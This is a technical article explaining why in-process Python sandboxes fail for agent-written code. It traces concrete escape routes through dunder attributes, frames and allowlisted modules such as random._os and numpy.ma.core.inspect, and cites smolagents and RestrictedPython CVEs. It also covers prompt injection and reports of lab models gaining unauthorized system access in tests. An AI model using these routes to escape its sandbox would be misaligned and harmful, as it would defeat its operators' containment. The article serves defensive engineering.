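# Why restricted Python environments fail to contain untrusted code, and how to run model-written Python instead

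## Restricted Python environments and the code they run

A restricted Python environment is a Python interpreter in which a host program has removed or guarded some names, imports or operations so that it can run untrusted code. Developers build these environments for formulas that customers type into a web application, for programming exercises and, increasingly, for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks the next step and writes a few lines of Python to carry it out. The code is untrusted because its author, whether a person or a model, may be hostile, manipulated by someone hostile, or mistaken.

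The arrangement is popular because the untrusted code runs inside the host's process, starts at once, and can exchange ordinary Python objects with the rest of the program. Python's maintainers do not recommend it. In Python's *Built-in functions*, the reference page for functions available without an import, the entry for `exec` opens with a warning that calling it on untrusted input "will lead to security vulnerabilities". That warning is fairly new. DanielRuf (2024) filed an issue with CPython, the standard implementation of the language, because the documentation had none, and said that a blog post on code injection through generative AI had prompted him to look. Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, a chapter of programming advice from the Linux distribution, states that sandboxing untrusted Python code does not work reliably.

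Neither page explains why, and the reasons are hard to guess without knowing what `exec` does.

### From a string to running code

`exec` takes a string of Python statements and runs it. (The related function `eval` takes a single expression and returns its value.) First, a parser turns the text into a syntax tree, or AST, in which each operation is a node. For `open('notes.txt')`, the tree has a call node, and beneath it a name node with the word `open` and a constant node with the file name. A compiler then turns the tree into bytecode, the compact instructions that the interpreter executes, and packs it into a code object. The interpreter runs the code object in a frame, its record of one piece of code in progress.

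The syntax tree contains the name `open`, but not the function it refers to. Python works out which object a name refers to only when the instruction runs. In an example from Python's *Execution model*, a program sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, changes `i` to 42, and then calls the function, which prints 42. Anyone who inspects a program before it runs can read the names but must infer which objects they will refer to.

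Python looks up names in namespaces, which are dictionaries that map names to objects. At the top level of a program, it searches the global namespace and then the builtins, the functions and types that need no import, such as `open`, `len` and `getattr`. A host that calls `exec(source)` with no other arguments gives the code its own current namespace, including its variables. Calling `exec(source, {})` withholds those variables but still provides the builtins. CPython finds the builtins by looking for the key `__builtins__` in the global dictionary, and if the caller has not supplied that key, CPython inserts it before the code starts. Palard (2016), in *__builtins__ propagation is misleading described in exec and eval documentation*, quoted the lines of C that do this and pointed out that the inserted value is a reference to the real dictionary of builtins. Code that overwrites the `len`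 entry there therefore overwrites `len` for the host as well.

A host that wants the builtins gone therefore has to supply the key itself, with an empty dictionary behind it:

```python
empty = {"__builtins__": {}}

eval("open('notes.txt')", empty)   # NameError: name 'open' is not defined
eval("len('abc')", empty)          # NameError: name 'len' is not defined
exec("import math", empty)         # ImportError: __import__ not found

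eval("'abc'.upper()", empty)       # 'ABC'
eval("'abc'.__class__", empty)     # <class 'str'>
```

The first three results look like a working sandbox. Even `import` fails, because an import statement calls the builtin function `__import__`, which was removed along with the other builtins.

The last two lines succeed because they don't look up any names. A quoted string is already an object when the code runs, and objects have attributes, which are values and methods that code reaches by writing a dot. Python finds an attribute through the object and its class, without consulting the dictionary that the host emptied. `__class__` is one of the dunder (double underscore) attributes, many of which expose the interpreter's internals. Printing a class's name is harmless, but a class is also an object with attributes, so code can keep following references from there. This is why the Python reference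 states that overriding `__builtins__` "is not a security mechanism: the executed code can still access all builtins".

Python's manual once offered this trick, which may be why it keeps turning up. The mailing-list thread *__builtins__ magic behavior* quotes an older edition that described a custom `__builtins__` as "a weak form of restricted execution". According to O'Reilly's *Restricted Execution*, an extract from a handbook of the period, a non-standard `__builtins__` made the interpreter treat the code as restricted and withhold some crucial internals from it. Two standard modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`, helped the host prepare the sandbox. Python 3 has neither the modules nor the special mode, so code still runs with a custom `__builtins__` dictionary, but the interpreter no longer withholds those internals.

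### How an import finds its module

A module is a file or library of Python code that a program loads by name. According to Python's *The import system*, Python first looks for the name in `sys.modules`, a dictionary of modules the interpreter has already loaded. If the name is there, the importing code receives the same module object that the host has been using. If not, Python tries a series of finders. The default finders look for modules built into the interpreter, modules stored inside it as "frozen" bytecode, and files on the import path, a list of locations such as directories and zip archives. Once a finder locates the module, a loader creates an empty module object, enters it in `sys.modules`, and runs the module's code to fill its namespace.

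Allowing untrusted code to import one module can also give it access to others. Importing a module runs its code, and the module's namespace then holds everything that code put there, including modules it imported for its own use. The importing code can reach these modules as attributes, and then those modules' own attributes. Python also makes a submodule an attribute of its parent whenever anything loads the submodule.

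Removing access to a module is also difficult. A host can set the module's entry in `sys.modules` to `None`, which makes the next import of that name fail, but the module object survives if another module still holds a reference to it. The host can instead replace `__import__` with a function that checks every request against a list. This controls the `import` statement, but according to the Python documentation, other mechanisms, including `importlib.import_module`, may bypass `__import__`.

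### Removed names, import lists and static checks

Most restricted environments combine the same three measures. The host removes names from the namespace, as in the example above. It allows only the modules on a list, or blocks the modules on a list. It also runs a static check, which inspects the source text or the syntax tree before execution and rejects programs that contain a forbidden pattern, such as a call to `eval` or an attribute that starts with an underscore. Python's `compile` can return a syntax tree instead of a code object, and it also accepts a tree as input, so a host can parse the program, examine the nodes and then compile that same tree.

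Each of these measures needs a list of what is forbidden or what is permitted. A blocklist permits everything it doesn't name, so whoever writes it has to anticipate every dangerous function, including those that libraries will add later. An allowlist is safer because it forbids anything its writer forgot to include. The agent library smolagents, from the AI company Hugging Face, uses an allowlist for imports. *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025) gives the default as eleven modules, including `math`, `re`, `datetime` and `random`. The list is sensible, but it doesn't restrict what a program can reach through those modules' attributes. Static checks have a related weakness because they match spellings. `getattr(x, 'foobar')` fetches the same value as `x.foobar`, but it takes the attribute's name as a string, which a program can compute instead of writing out.

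These restrictions operate inside the process they are supposed to protect. The emptied dictionary, the import list and the checking function are Python objects in the same memory as the untrusted code. An outer boundary, by contrast, is a limit that the operating system, a virtual machine or another runtime enforces from outside the Python interpreter.

Suppose a program in a restricted environment finds a route back to `open`. If nothing surrounds that environment, the program has escaped and can read any file the host can read. Inside an outer boundary, the program can still call `open`, but the operating system refuses any file the process has no right to read, however the source spelled the call. Python's *Execution model* says that the operating system isolates processes from one another and manages what each may use, whereas the threads of one process share all of its resources. Python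 can also run several interpreters within one process, each with its own `sys.modules`, but files, sockets and environment variables belong to the process, so a second interpreter is not an outer boundary either.

### Code that nobody reads first

A programmer writes ordinary software, a colleague may read it, tests exercise it, and the version they checked is the one that reaches production. These checks can fail, but an outsider who wants to add a harmful line has to get it past someone. Code that a program assembles while it is running doesn't go through these checks. Real Python's tutorial *Python's exec()* notes that when a program builds a string of code from parts that arrive at different times, the programmer can rarely be certain what the string will contain.

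When a language model writes the code, this uncertainty is normal. Williams, who writes for the security firm NCC Group, recalls first reacting to the fact that smolagents takes code from the model's response and executes it immediately, without review. He still built with it, and in one experiment the model wrote a short loop that called another agent for each of eleven items. Issuing those calls one at a time would have taken many more rounds of inference. Roucher (2026) claims in *smolagents 1.25.0*, the project's own description of its May release, that agents which write their actions as code need 30% fewer steps than agents which fill in a structured form for each tool call. The saving comes from letting the model write loops and conditions that nobody anticipated. Requiring approval for every snippet would lose much of that saving, and a developer can learn little from testing one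 snippet about what the model will write next.

Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's guide to the problem, gives four ways in which such code can turn out harmful:

- The model makes a mistake. It is trying to help and produces a damaging command.
- The model itself is compromised. Somebody has tampered with it, or the developer has picked an untrusted one, and it generates harmful code by design. The guide calls this a supply chain attack.
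- The agent reads hostile text. It visits a web page, the page contains instructions, and the instructions end up in the agent's memory alongside the real task. This is prompt injection.
- The agent is open to the public, and a stranger phrases requests so that it writes the code the stranger wants.

The guide rates the risk from plain error as low, though it notes that people have seen models attempt dangerous commands. It rates the risk from a compromised model as extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure, and says that running its examples of targeted malicious code would require a supply chain attack. This seems to understate the risk, because the last two routes on the guide's own list work on a model that nobody has tampered with. Williams tested this on an agent whose developer had added common data libraries to the import list. Acting as an attacker with some control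 over the prompt, he got an untampered model to write code that read and wrote files on the host's disk, though not every time.

Model error, the first item on the list, can go beyond a slip such as a wrong path in a delete command. An agent can also try to get around a restriction without any hostile person directing it, because it works in a loop. In Roucher's description, the output of each snippet goes back into the agent's memory, where the model can use it to write the next snippet. When the restricted environment refuses an operation, the refusal may well come back as an error message, and the model may then try another way to finish its task. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each reported that their own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems while running with reduced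 safeguards in security tests.

### What the restriction is for, and what the process holds

Before examining any particular check, the person responsible has to decide whether the restriction is meant to stop accidents or an adversary, because the same mechanism can work well against one and be useless against the other.

A check that stops nineteen out of twenty damaging commands prevents most of the trouble if the commands are honest mistakes, but an adversary will look for the twentieth and needs to find it only once. A check against accidents can therefore be judged by how often it helps, but if the code may be adversarial, what matters is whether any way past the check exists. Restricted environments do quite well against accidents. For instance, the smolagents interpreter cuts off a runaway loop after a million iterations, which helps when a model writes a loop without an exit condition.

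The distinction also helps in reading what vendors say about their own safeguards. Hugging Face reports that it has used its interpreter in a variety of cases and never observed any damage. This is decent evidence about accidents but almost no evidence about deliberate attacks, which those cases presumably did not include. In a later announcement of additional checks, Hugging Face promises to reduce "accidental security vulnerabilities" and adds that local execution is never completely safe. By version 1.25.0 the wording was stronger, and Roucher states that the local interpreter "is not a security boundary" and tells developers not to run untrusted code in it.

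Three of the four sources of harm involve a hostile person. The fourth, the model's own mistakes, is accidental, though after the reports from the laboratories perhaps not entirely. A developer therefore cannot assume that any harm will be accidental just because the users are friendly. An agent that serves one trusted colleague but reads web pages or incoming e-mail takes input from anyone who can publish a page or send a message, so its restrictions have to be judged by how well they withstand deliberate attack.

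It is also necessary to establish what the host process can read, write and contact, because code that escapes gains the same access. Python's *Execution model* lists memory, file handles, sockets and environment variables among the resources that the operating system assigns to a process. For a particular deployment, this means recording which directories the account can open and which it can change, whether a database connection is already open, whether the environment variables include an API key, and which machines on the internal network will answer a request from the process. Even if the process holds no secrets, code can still fill the disk. Hugging Face gives the example of a loop that uses a permitted image library to save thousands of pictures.

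The inventory also has to cover any isolated environment. The same guide recommends remote sandboxes and containers, and its multi-agent examples pass the developer's Hugging Face access token into them as an environment variable because the agents inside need it to call their models. Code in the container can then read the token. That code may no longer be able to reach the developer's files, which is a large improvement, but it can still do anything on the developer's account that the token allows.

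A student who runs a model's code on a spare laptop, with nothing on it and no hostile text coming in, can reasonably use a restricted environment as a guard rail without further containment. That isn't enough for a company that runs a public agent in the process that holds its customer database, however long the blocklist. Most cases fall between these, and for them it makes sense to work from the inside outwards. The first step is to trace what code can reach from an ordinary value in an emptied namespace, and the second is to check what each permitted import exposes. If there is a static check, the next step is to test whether the program it inspects is the program that will run, before deciding what to rely on it for. After that come a search for native code, since Python-level rules don't govern compiled routines beneath the Python layer, and a review of any blocklist's patch history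 to see how often its maintainers have had to extend it. The outer boundary comes last because the earlier checks show how much it will have to contain, but anyone already running untrusted code should put one in place first.

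## Trace what code can reach from an ordinary object

When a host empties a namespace, it removes the name `open` but not the function. Python discards an object only when nothing refers to it, and the host's own builtins dictionary, among other things, still refers to `open`. Untrusted code can no longer look up the function by name, but it can still reach it if a chain of references leads there from an object the code already has.

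Programmers call this network of objects and references the object graph, and an object is reachable if code can get to it by following references. Restricted code always has an object to start from, because it can contain a quoted string or define a function, and the host usually gives it some tools and variables. Four kinds of reference matter most, and each has an ordinary use in Python.

### From a value to every loaded class

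Every value refers to its class through the attribute `__class__`. Python needs this reference for each method call, because it finds the `upper` in `'abc'.upper()` on the class `str`, not on the string itself. A class also refers to the class it inherits from, where Python looks for methods that the first class doesn't define. Every chain of these references ends at the base class `object`.

Each class also keeps a list of the classes that inherit directly from it, and the method `__subclasses__()` returns those still in memory. CPython uses the list to apply changes in a class to everything that inherits from it. Code that calls `__subclasses__()` on `object`, then on each class returned, and so on, can reach every class in the process, including classes from modules it isn't allowed to import.

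In this example the host defines a class and never passes it to the restricted code:

```python
class Invoice:
    pass

empty = {"__builtins__": {}}
eval("'abc'.__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()[-1].__name__", empty)   # 'Invoice'
```

The expression visits six objects and follows five references:

```
'abc' ---__class__---> str ---__base__---> object

|
                                      __subclasses__()

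|

v
'Invoice' <--__name__-- Invoice <--[-1]-- list of classes
```

The classes are listed in the order they were defined, so the last one is the class the host defined most recently. Just before the last step, the code held that class and could have created an instance or called its methods. Some of the classes loaded in a typical process can load modules or start other programs.

Checkmarx's *The Glass Sandbox* applied the same kind of walk to `pandas.eval`, the expression evaluator in a popular data-analysis library. The researchers limited the local and global dictionaries to a few chosen entries, but an expression that began with an empty tuple still ran a command on the host. The pandas maintainers replied that they had never designed the function as a safe sandbox.

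Python can't work without `__class__` and inheritance. Method calls depend on both, and `pickle`, the standard module for saving objects, records an object's class so that it can rebuild the object later. Abstract base classes, which Python added in 2008, use `__subclasses__`, the method that lists a class's subclasses, to decide whether one class counts as a subclass of another. *Securing Python*, a 2006 design document by the core developer Brett Cannon, had proposed deleting that method, and Cannon remarked in it that he had never seen real-world code use `__subclasses__`.

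### From a function to the module that defined it

A function written in Python holds a reference to the global namespace of the module that defined it, available through the attribute `__globals__`. It needs this reference because it looks up global names in its own module, whoever calls it. For example, if a host module imports a database library and defines a function `lookup` that uses it, `lookup` must still find the library when an agent calls it from another namespace. Removing the reference would break any function that uses a helper, a constant or an import from its own file. Hiding only the attribute would do less damage, but debuggers read it, and so does `typing.get_type_hints`, which turns annotations written as text into real types.

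A function that the untrusted code defines itself gives it no new access this way, since the function's global namespace is the emptied one. But the host's functions do. An agent's tools are usually ordinary Python functions, and each one gives the code access to everything in the file where the developer wrote it, such as settings, open connections and imported modules. It also gives access to the full builtins, because CPython puts a reference to them in each module's namespace.

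Moving a secret out of the module and into an enclosing function doesn't hide it either. In 2009 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, started a mailing-list thread about a developer known as tav, who wanted to revive restricted execution (van Rossum, 2009). Ivan Krstić posted a small test in the thread. A host function took a password and returned an inner function that returned only the password's hash. Python keeps the password in a closure, which stores the outer variables that the inner function still needs. Krstić showed that untrusted code could read the password from the closure through the inner function's attributes. With tav's patch, the same read failed.

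### From an exception to the caller's variables

When code raises an exception, Python stores a traceback in the exception's `__traceback__` attribute. The traceback is a chain of records running from the place that caught the exception to the place that raised it. Each record points to a frame, which gives access to a call's local variables, the global namespace it ran in, and its caller's frame.

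The agent's code can follow this chain in two directions to read the host's variables. If a tool connects to a service with an API key and then raises an exception, the code can catch it and read the key from the local variables of the tool's frame in the traceback. The code can also work outwards from its own frame. If the host called `exec` inside a function, the next frame out is that function's, and the code can read the function's current local variables there.

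Python exposes all this for debugging. The list of files and line numbers in an error report comes from the traceback. A debugger reads a paused program's frames to show its variables, and the standard `logging` module searches the frames to find the line that logged a message. The interpreter also needs a record of the caller in order to return to it.

### From a built-in function to its module

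Many restricted environments leave `len` in place, because a function that counts the items in a list seems safe. But a function written in C refers to the object it belongs to, through the attribute `__self__`. For the method `'abc'.upper` that object is the string. For `len` it is the module that contains all the builtins:

```python
one = {"__builtins__": {}, "len": len}
eval("len.__self__.__name__", one)   # 'builtins'
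```

Unless something else blocks the attribute, a host that gives back `len` has given back the whole module, with `open` in it.

A program can store `'abc'.upper` in a variable and call it later only because the method keeps a reference to its string. CPython's pickling code also relies on this reference to distinguish functions, which it can save by name, from methods, which it must save together with the objects they belong to. A host might try to avoid the problem by wrapping `len` in a short Python function. The wrapper has no `__self__`, but its `__globals__` leads to the host's module and from there to the same builtins.

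### A guard that covered some of the references

The smolagents library's local interpreter walks through the syntax tree and carries out each operation itself instead of calling `exec`, so it can make checks that emptying a dictionary does not allow. Hugging Face also added a layer that inspects every value an operation returns. It allows safe built-in types, such as numbers, strings and lists, and blocks dangerous functions and modules.

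In September 2025 the software company JFrog reported in *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* that this interpreter's validation of dunder attributes was incomplete. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-9959. The demonstration gave the interpreter no tools and no extra imports. The test code defined a function that did nothing, which passed every check, and started from that function. It then fetched attributes by passing their names as strings to special methods. This led from the function to its class, then to `object` and the list of subclasses, which included a class that starts other programs. The interpreter's checks covered some dunder attributes, but this route needed only a few that they missed.

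OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, repeats JFrog's statement that the attack requires prompt injection. That requirement isn't much of an obstacle if the agent reads web pages. Version 1.21.0 contains the fix, which Aikido (2025), a security vendor's database, describes as blocking every dunder method not on an allowlist. This rule is better than the old one because it also blocks methods its writer never thought of.

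NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, from the United States' vulnerability database, classes that fix as incomplete, however, and places the remaining weakness in other parts of the same file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates the record to 27 March 2026 and adds that an exploit is public and that the vendor did not respond to an early report. It also lists three severity scores for the flaw, which are low, medium or high depending on the version of the scoring system, so a team that ranks its work by score could easily put this flaw at the bottom. JFrog advises developers not to use the local interpreter for agents and to choose another executor.

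### Attributes that an underscore rule misses

A common rule rejects any attribute whose name begins with an underscore. It is a sensible rule as far as it goes. `__class__`, `__globals__`, `__traceback__` and `__self__` all begin with one, so it blocks the opening step of every route described above, at least when the code writes the attribute after a dot. (String formatting can also fetch attributes that a template names inside quoted text.)

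Frames and the objects around them follow another naming convention, a short prefix for the type and then an underscore. A frame has `f_back` for its caller, `f_locals` for its local variables and `f_globals` for its global namespace. A traceback record has `tb_frame`. Code that cannot write `__traceback__` can still reach a frame through a generator, which is a piece of code that pauses after each value it produces. The generator has to keep its frame during the pause, because it will resume with the same variables, and it exposes that frame as `gi_frame`:

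```python
eval("(c for c in 'abc').gi_frame.f_code.co_name", empty)   # '<genexpr>'
```

The result is only the label that Python gives to such expressions. None of the attributes in the line begins with an underscore.

RestrictedPython, a library from the Zope web framework that accepts only a subset of Python, applied an underscore rule and had this gap. OSV's *GHSA-wqc8-x2pr-7jqh* (2023) records that it allowed generators but did not check access to stack frames or their attributes, and rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10. While a generator is running, its frame links to its caller's frame, which links to the next caller's, and so on. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-37271* (2023) explains that an attacker could follow these links past the point where the host had called RestrictedPython and escape the sandbox. Versions 5.3 and 6.1 fixed the flaw. tav's patch had guarded `gi_frame` against this route fourteen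 years earlier.

### Why closing one route proves little

The patch was six lines long, and tav offered it as the absolute minimum needed to secure the interpreter. For Python 2.5, it blocked access to two attributes, `__subclasses__` and `gi_frame`. The next release, 2.6, needed a third guard, for `gi_code`. Benjamin Peterson, another developer in the thread, asked whether the project wanted to commit to maintaining such guards while the language kept changing, since each change would surely bring new ways around them.

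Later versions of Python have proved him right. Python 3 attached the traceback to the exception object, whereas code previously had to get it from the `sys` module. Python 3.5 added coroutines, functions that can pause while they wait for something, and they expose a frame as `cr_frame`. Python 3.6 added asynchronous generators, which expose one as `ag_frame`. None of these changes was about security, so someone maintaining a list of forbidden attributes would have had to notice the new ones in the release notes for unrelated features.

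The same thing had already happened to `rexec` and `Bastion`, the modules that once supported restricted execution. They had known bugs, and according to Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, new-style classes made matters worse. These classes brought built-in types and programmers' own classes together under `object`, which created the path from a string to every loaded class. A contributor to *In defense of Capabilities*, a later thread on Python's developer list, wrote that he would love to believe all such holes could be plugged, but that the experience with `rexec` proved otherwise.

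Even on a single version of Python, the graph depends on what the process has loaded. Each import adds classes beneath `object`, and untrusted code can reach those classes even if the host imported the library for its own use and forbids the untrusted code to import it. A check that runs when the server starts may therefore miss classes added an hour later, when another request loads a PDF library.

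This affects how a defender should test. Checkmarx's demonstration picks a class by its position in the list, whereas JFrog's searches the list by name, because the position can differ between runtimes. A test suite that replays an attack with a fixed position may therefore report that the environment blocked it when the class has only moved. The harmless reads in this section avoid that problem, but only a successful read is conclusive. An environment that returns `'builtins'` for the expression with `len` has exposed the module. If it refuses, the tester has learned only that one spelling of one route fails on this version with these modules loaded.

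### What a language needs before references can confine code

Restricting code by limiting what it can refer to is an old and respected idea. Security researchers call such a reference a capability, because it both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Zooko, a developer who argued for the approach on Python's mailing list, liked that programmers could manage access with their ordinary skills, without learning a separate policy language. Van Rossum answered that Python's old restricted mode was already a kind of capability system, since it closed a number of loopholes and then controlled which builtins the code received. Emptying the `__builtins__` dictionary in Python 3 also limits which builtins the code is given, but it leaves those loopholes open.

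*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis that sets out the object-capability model, lists every way an object Bob can get a reference to an object Carol. Bob may have had the reference from the beginning, Bob may have created Carol, or Bob's creator may have built the reference in. Otherwise, something that already refers to both Bob and Carol must pass Bob the reference. All access therefore comes from earlier access, which Miller sums up as "only connectivity begets connectivity", and two parts of the object graph with no reference between them can never become connected.

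In Miller's model, plain data such as the number 7 gives its holder information but no access to anything else. Emptying a namespace is meant to leave untrusted code with only this kind of data, but Python doesn't separate information from access. A Python string leads to `str`, then to `object`, and then to every class in the process.

The model also depends on what programs cannot do. Miller names three things that a language has to prohibit:

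- Forged pointers. C++ fails here, because a program can turn a whole number into a pointer.
- Direct access to another object's private state.
- Mutable static state, meaning variables that belong to a class or to the whole program. Two objects can communicate through these without either one holding a reference to the other. Java and Smalltalk fail on this point.

Zooko (2003), in *Re: Capabilities*, credits Miller for a similar list that adds a requirement for the standard library. The library should provide each power separately, so that access to a harmless function doesn't also give access to a dangerous one, and code should have no "ambient authority", meaning power it holds without being given a reference. Cannon's design document lists its own three requirements and concludes that Python meets one of them.

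| What the language must guarantee | Who requires it | Standard Python |
|---|---|---|
| Code cannot forge a reference | Miller, Zooko, *Securing Python* | Holds for pure Python code, though native code can break it |
| Outsiders cannot read an object's private state | Miller, Zooko, *Securing Python* | Fails |
| Separate parts of a program share no changeable state by default | Miller, *Securing Python* | Fails |
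| The library grants powers one at a time, and code starts with none | Zooko | Fails |

The lack of private state does the most damage because it defeats the normal way of lending out a limited power. Miller describes this pattern, called the caretaker, which David Redell published in 1974. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a while, so she gives him a forwarder that passes his requests to Carol until Alice turns off a hidden switch. This works if Bob cannot look inside the forwarder. In Python, he can read its closure, as Krstić's test did with the password, and take the direct reference to Carol. A tool that checks a file path and then calls `open` has the same weakness, because the tool itself must be able to reach `open`.

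Python's designers chose this openness. MadMode's *Capability idioms for python, part 2* contrasts the capability requirement, that code can reach an object's internals only if the object allows it, with the Python community's saying that "we are all consenting adults". That attitude is reasonable among colleagues who share a program, but less so when a model writes code from a stranger's prompt.

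Cannon noticed that objects written in C can keep references in memory that Python code cannot inspect, so he planned to write the protective forwarders in C. He also gave up on separating objects within one interpreter and made the whole interpreter the security boundary. The plan still required changes that would affect all Python users, including removing `__subclasses__` and the constructors of certain dangerous types. Cannon presented it to the other developers in July 2006 in *new security doc using object-capabilities*. Armin Rigo objected that such changes would break existing programs and never get into mainstream CPython. Cannon replied that he meant to remove only selected constructors, and that he would accept waiting for Python 3 if necessary.

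Eleven months later, Cannon (2007) announced a working version in *Secured CPython interpreter in embedded situations*. It covered resources that Python represents as objects, such as files, but not memory or processor time. He added that nobody had yet told him of a hole in the design. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because few people had used the interpreter. The Python Wiki lists a paper from the same line of work, *Controlling Access to Resources Within The Python Interpreter*, by Cannon and Eric Wohlstadter of the University of British Columbia. When Python 3 came out, it still included `__subclasses__`.

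Another option is to restrict the language itself. Joe-E does this for Java, for example by requiring that static variables never change. According to the wiki, CapPython is a subset of Python based on the same principle. The hard part then becomes checking that a given program stays within the subset.

In *Challenge*, Victor Stinner (2010), who wrote the sandbox pysandbox, distinguishes protecting Python objects from protecting the operating system's resources. He says a foolproof sandbox has to sit between the Python process and the operating system. Running the code in a separate process also makes the object graph much less dangerous. If the host sends that process plain text, it passes no object references. The code can still get from a string to every class loaded in its own process, but `Invoice` is not among them.

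## Check what each permitted import brings with it

A host that blocks every route through classes, functions and frames still has to decide which modules untrusted code may import. Most hosts use a list of permitted module names. A module is an object with attributes, so permission to import it is also permission to use everything reachable from it. The list is therefore harder to judge than it looks, because importing `random` or `statistics` gives code access to more than functions for random numbers or averages.

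### How a module exposes its own imports

A module's namespace holds the modules it imported as well as the functions it defines. If a module begins with `import os as _os`, other code can reach `os` through the module's `_os` attribute, which gives that code access to files, processes and environment variables.

Python has no way to mark an import as private. A leading underscore is a convention for names that other code shouldn't rely on, but the interpreter doesn't enforce it. `__all__`, a module's list of public names, only controls what `from module import *` copies. Deleting the name after the import breaks any function in the file that uses it, because functions look up global names each time they run.

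Permitted modules import other modules, so an allowlist of a dozen names can expose much of the standard library.

### Eleven permitted modules in smolagents

Merrill followed these references in smolagents soon after Hugging Face released it, in *Smoltalk*, a write-up for IBM's X-Force security team. The eleven modules on the default allowlist were `collections`, `datetime`, `itertools`, `math`, `queue`, `random`, `re`, `stat`, `statistics`, `time` and `unicodedata`. The interpreter enforced the list, so a snippet that tried to import `os` stopped with an error. The documentation at the time called the list safe and said that "all the most obvious attacks shouldn't be an issue".

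Merrill read the source of the permitted modules and found that three of them led to `os` anyway. In ordinary Python the routes look like this:

```python
import random, statistics, queue

random._os.__name__               # 'os'
statistics.random._os.__name__    # 'os'
queue.threading._os.__name__      # 'os'
```

Each of these imports has a legitimate purpose. `random` uses `os` to reseed its generator when a process copies itself. `statistics` uses `random` to draw samples from a distribution. `queue` needs the locks in `threading`, which imports `os`. Each time, the untrusted code gets the complete `os` module, as Merrill confirmed by having the code print a line of text through the operating system's shell.

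Merrill described this as quick digging, and three is a low count. Two more modules on the list lead to `sys`, which holds the interpreter's own state:

```python
import collections, re

collections._sys.__name__    # 'sys'
re.enum.sys.__name__         # 'sys'
```

Code that can reach `sys` can normally get `os` from `sys.modules`. That makes at least five of the eleven. Compiled modules such as `math` and `itertools` are cleaner because they keep no imported modules in their namespaces.

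### How Hugging Face tightened the interpreter

Hugging Face responded quickly to Merrill's report. *Smolagents*, a copy of the release notes published by the security company Safety, lists the changes that followed. In version 1.10.0, the interpreter began checking whether an operation had returned a dangerous module. In version 1.11.0, it applied the security check to every evaluation and blocked any module the developer had not authorized, instead of only those listed as dangerous.

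This is a good design because any chain of attributes that leads to `os` ends by returning a module object, which the interpreter can block without tracing the chain. By version 1.13.0, the Hugging Face guide showed an attempt to use `random._os` failing with the error "Forbidden access to module: os".

The check on modules doesn't cover individual functions that a permitted module has imported from another module. A permitted module that runs `from os import` followed by a function's name holds that function but not `os` itself. For these functions, the interpreter had a separate blocklist of dangerous functions. Version 1.11.0 had to correct a typo in that list and repair the check for one of its best-known entries.

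Version 1.13.0 then loosened the rule for modules. The developers had debated whether someone authorizing a package such as `numpy`, which contains many submodules, should have to name each submodule or should get all of them, with a blocklist to catch the dangerous ones. The release notes say that naming each one "is safer" but that permitting them all is "much more practical", and the developers chose the practical option. One name on the allowlist now permits a whole package, except for the submodules that the blocklist's author thought to block.

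A researcher identified CVE-2025-5120 in the next release, 1.14.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an attacker could use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host, despite the interpreter's static and dynamic checks. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0. OSV does not name the module involved, so a developer on an older version can't tell from the entry which import to remove. It is unclear whether the decision in 1.13.0 contributed. OSV lists every version before 1.17.0 as affected, which would mean the flaw predates that decision, but it also marks the version that introduced the flaw as unknown.

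The severity is uncertain too. PYSEC-2026-542 scores the flaw 9.9 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) scores it 7.6. The lower score is based on the assumptions that the attack needs a user to act and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. Neither assumption suits an agent that runs on a company's server and browses the web unattended.

Hugging Face changed its description of the interpreter more slowly than it changed the code. An early version of its guide called the interpreter "more secure" than ordinary Python and "designed for security". The guide for version 1.13.0 kept "more secure" but added that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. For version 1.25.0, the technical reference, *Python code executors*, called the interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code", but the project description, by Roucher, told developers not to use it for that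 purpose. The reference for version 1.26.0 resolved this contradiction by stating that the interpreter is "not a security sandbox".

By then the interpreter had many more checks than when the documentation called it secure by design, but the maintainers had learned how much those checks let through. When assessing a similar product, it's worth reading the security policy and the reference page as well as the tutorial, and trusting whichever describes the weakest protection.

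### A route through numpy with no underscores

The same problem affected Agenta, an open-source platform for developing applications on language models. Its users could supply Python code as an evaluator, which the server ran inside its own API process under RestrictedPython. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27952 Detail*, Agenta's developers had wrongly put `numpy` on the list of safe packages, so anyone with an account could escape RestrictedPython and run arbitrary code on the API server.

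The route to `os` was `numpy.ma.core.inspect`. The submodule `numpy.ma` handles arrays with missing values, and its core file imports `inspect`, the standard module for examining functions, classes and frames. Through `inspect`, code can reach `sys.modules`, the table of loaded modules, and get `os` from it.

RestrictedPython's underscore rule would have blocked `random._os`, but not the numpy route, because no name in it begins with an underscore. Numpy's developers were writing numerical software, not a sandbox, so they had no reason to give `inspect` a name the rule would block. The protection such a rule provides therefore depends on the naming habits of every package on the allowlist.

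Agenta first fixed the flaw in version 0.48.1 by removing `numpy` from the allowlist, which closed the route but meant evaluators could no longer use it for array arithmetic. This was the right emergency measure, but the developers still had to vet every other package on the list, and vet it again at each release. From version 0.60 they replaced the RestrictedPython sandbox with a different execution model, so they no longer relied on that vetting.

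### When the permitted function is the danger

In the cases so far, code reached a module that nobody had meant to permit. But some modules have documented functions that read files, load stored objects or open network connections. If such a module is authorized, a check that refuses unauthorized modules won't stop code from using those functions.

The file access that Williams demonstrated was of this sort. He took his import list from an example in Hugging Face's course on agents, which more than 100,000 people had joined. The example permitted six extra libraries, including `pandas`, `numpy` and `json`, without a warning. `pandas` and `numpy` have to read and write files because people use them to analyse data stored in files. `json` fits better with `random`, although Williams counts it as the same kind of risk as `pandas` and `numpy`. Its documented functions work on text or on a file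 that is already open, but it imports `codecs`, which has its own `open` function.

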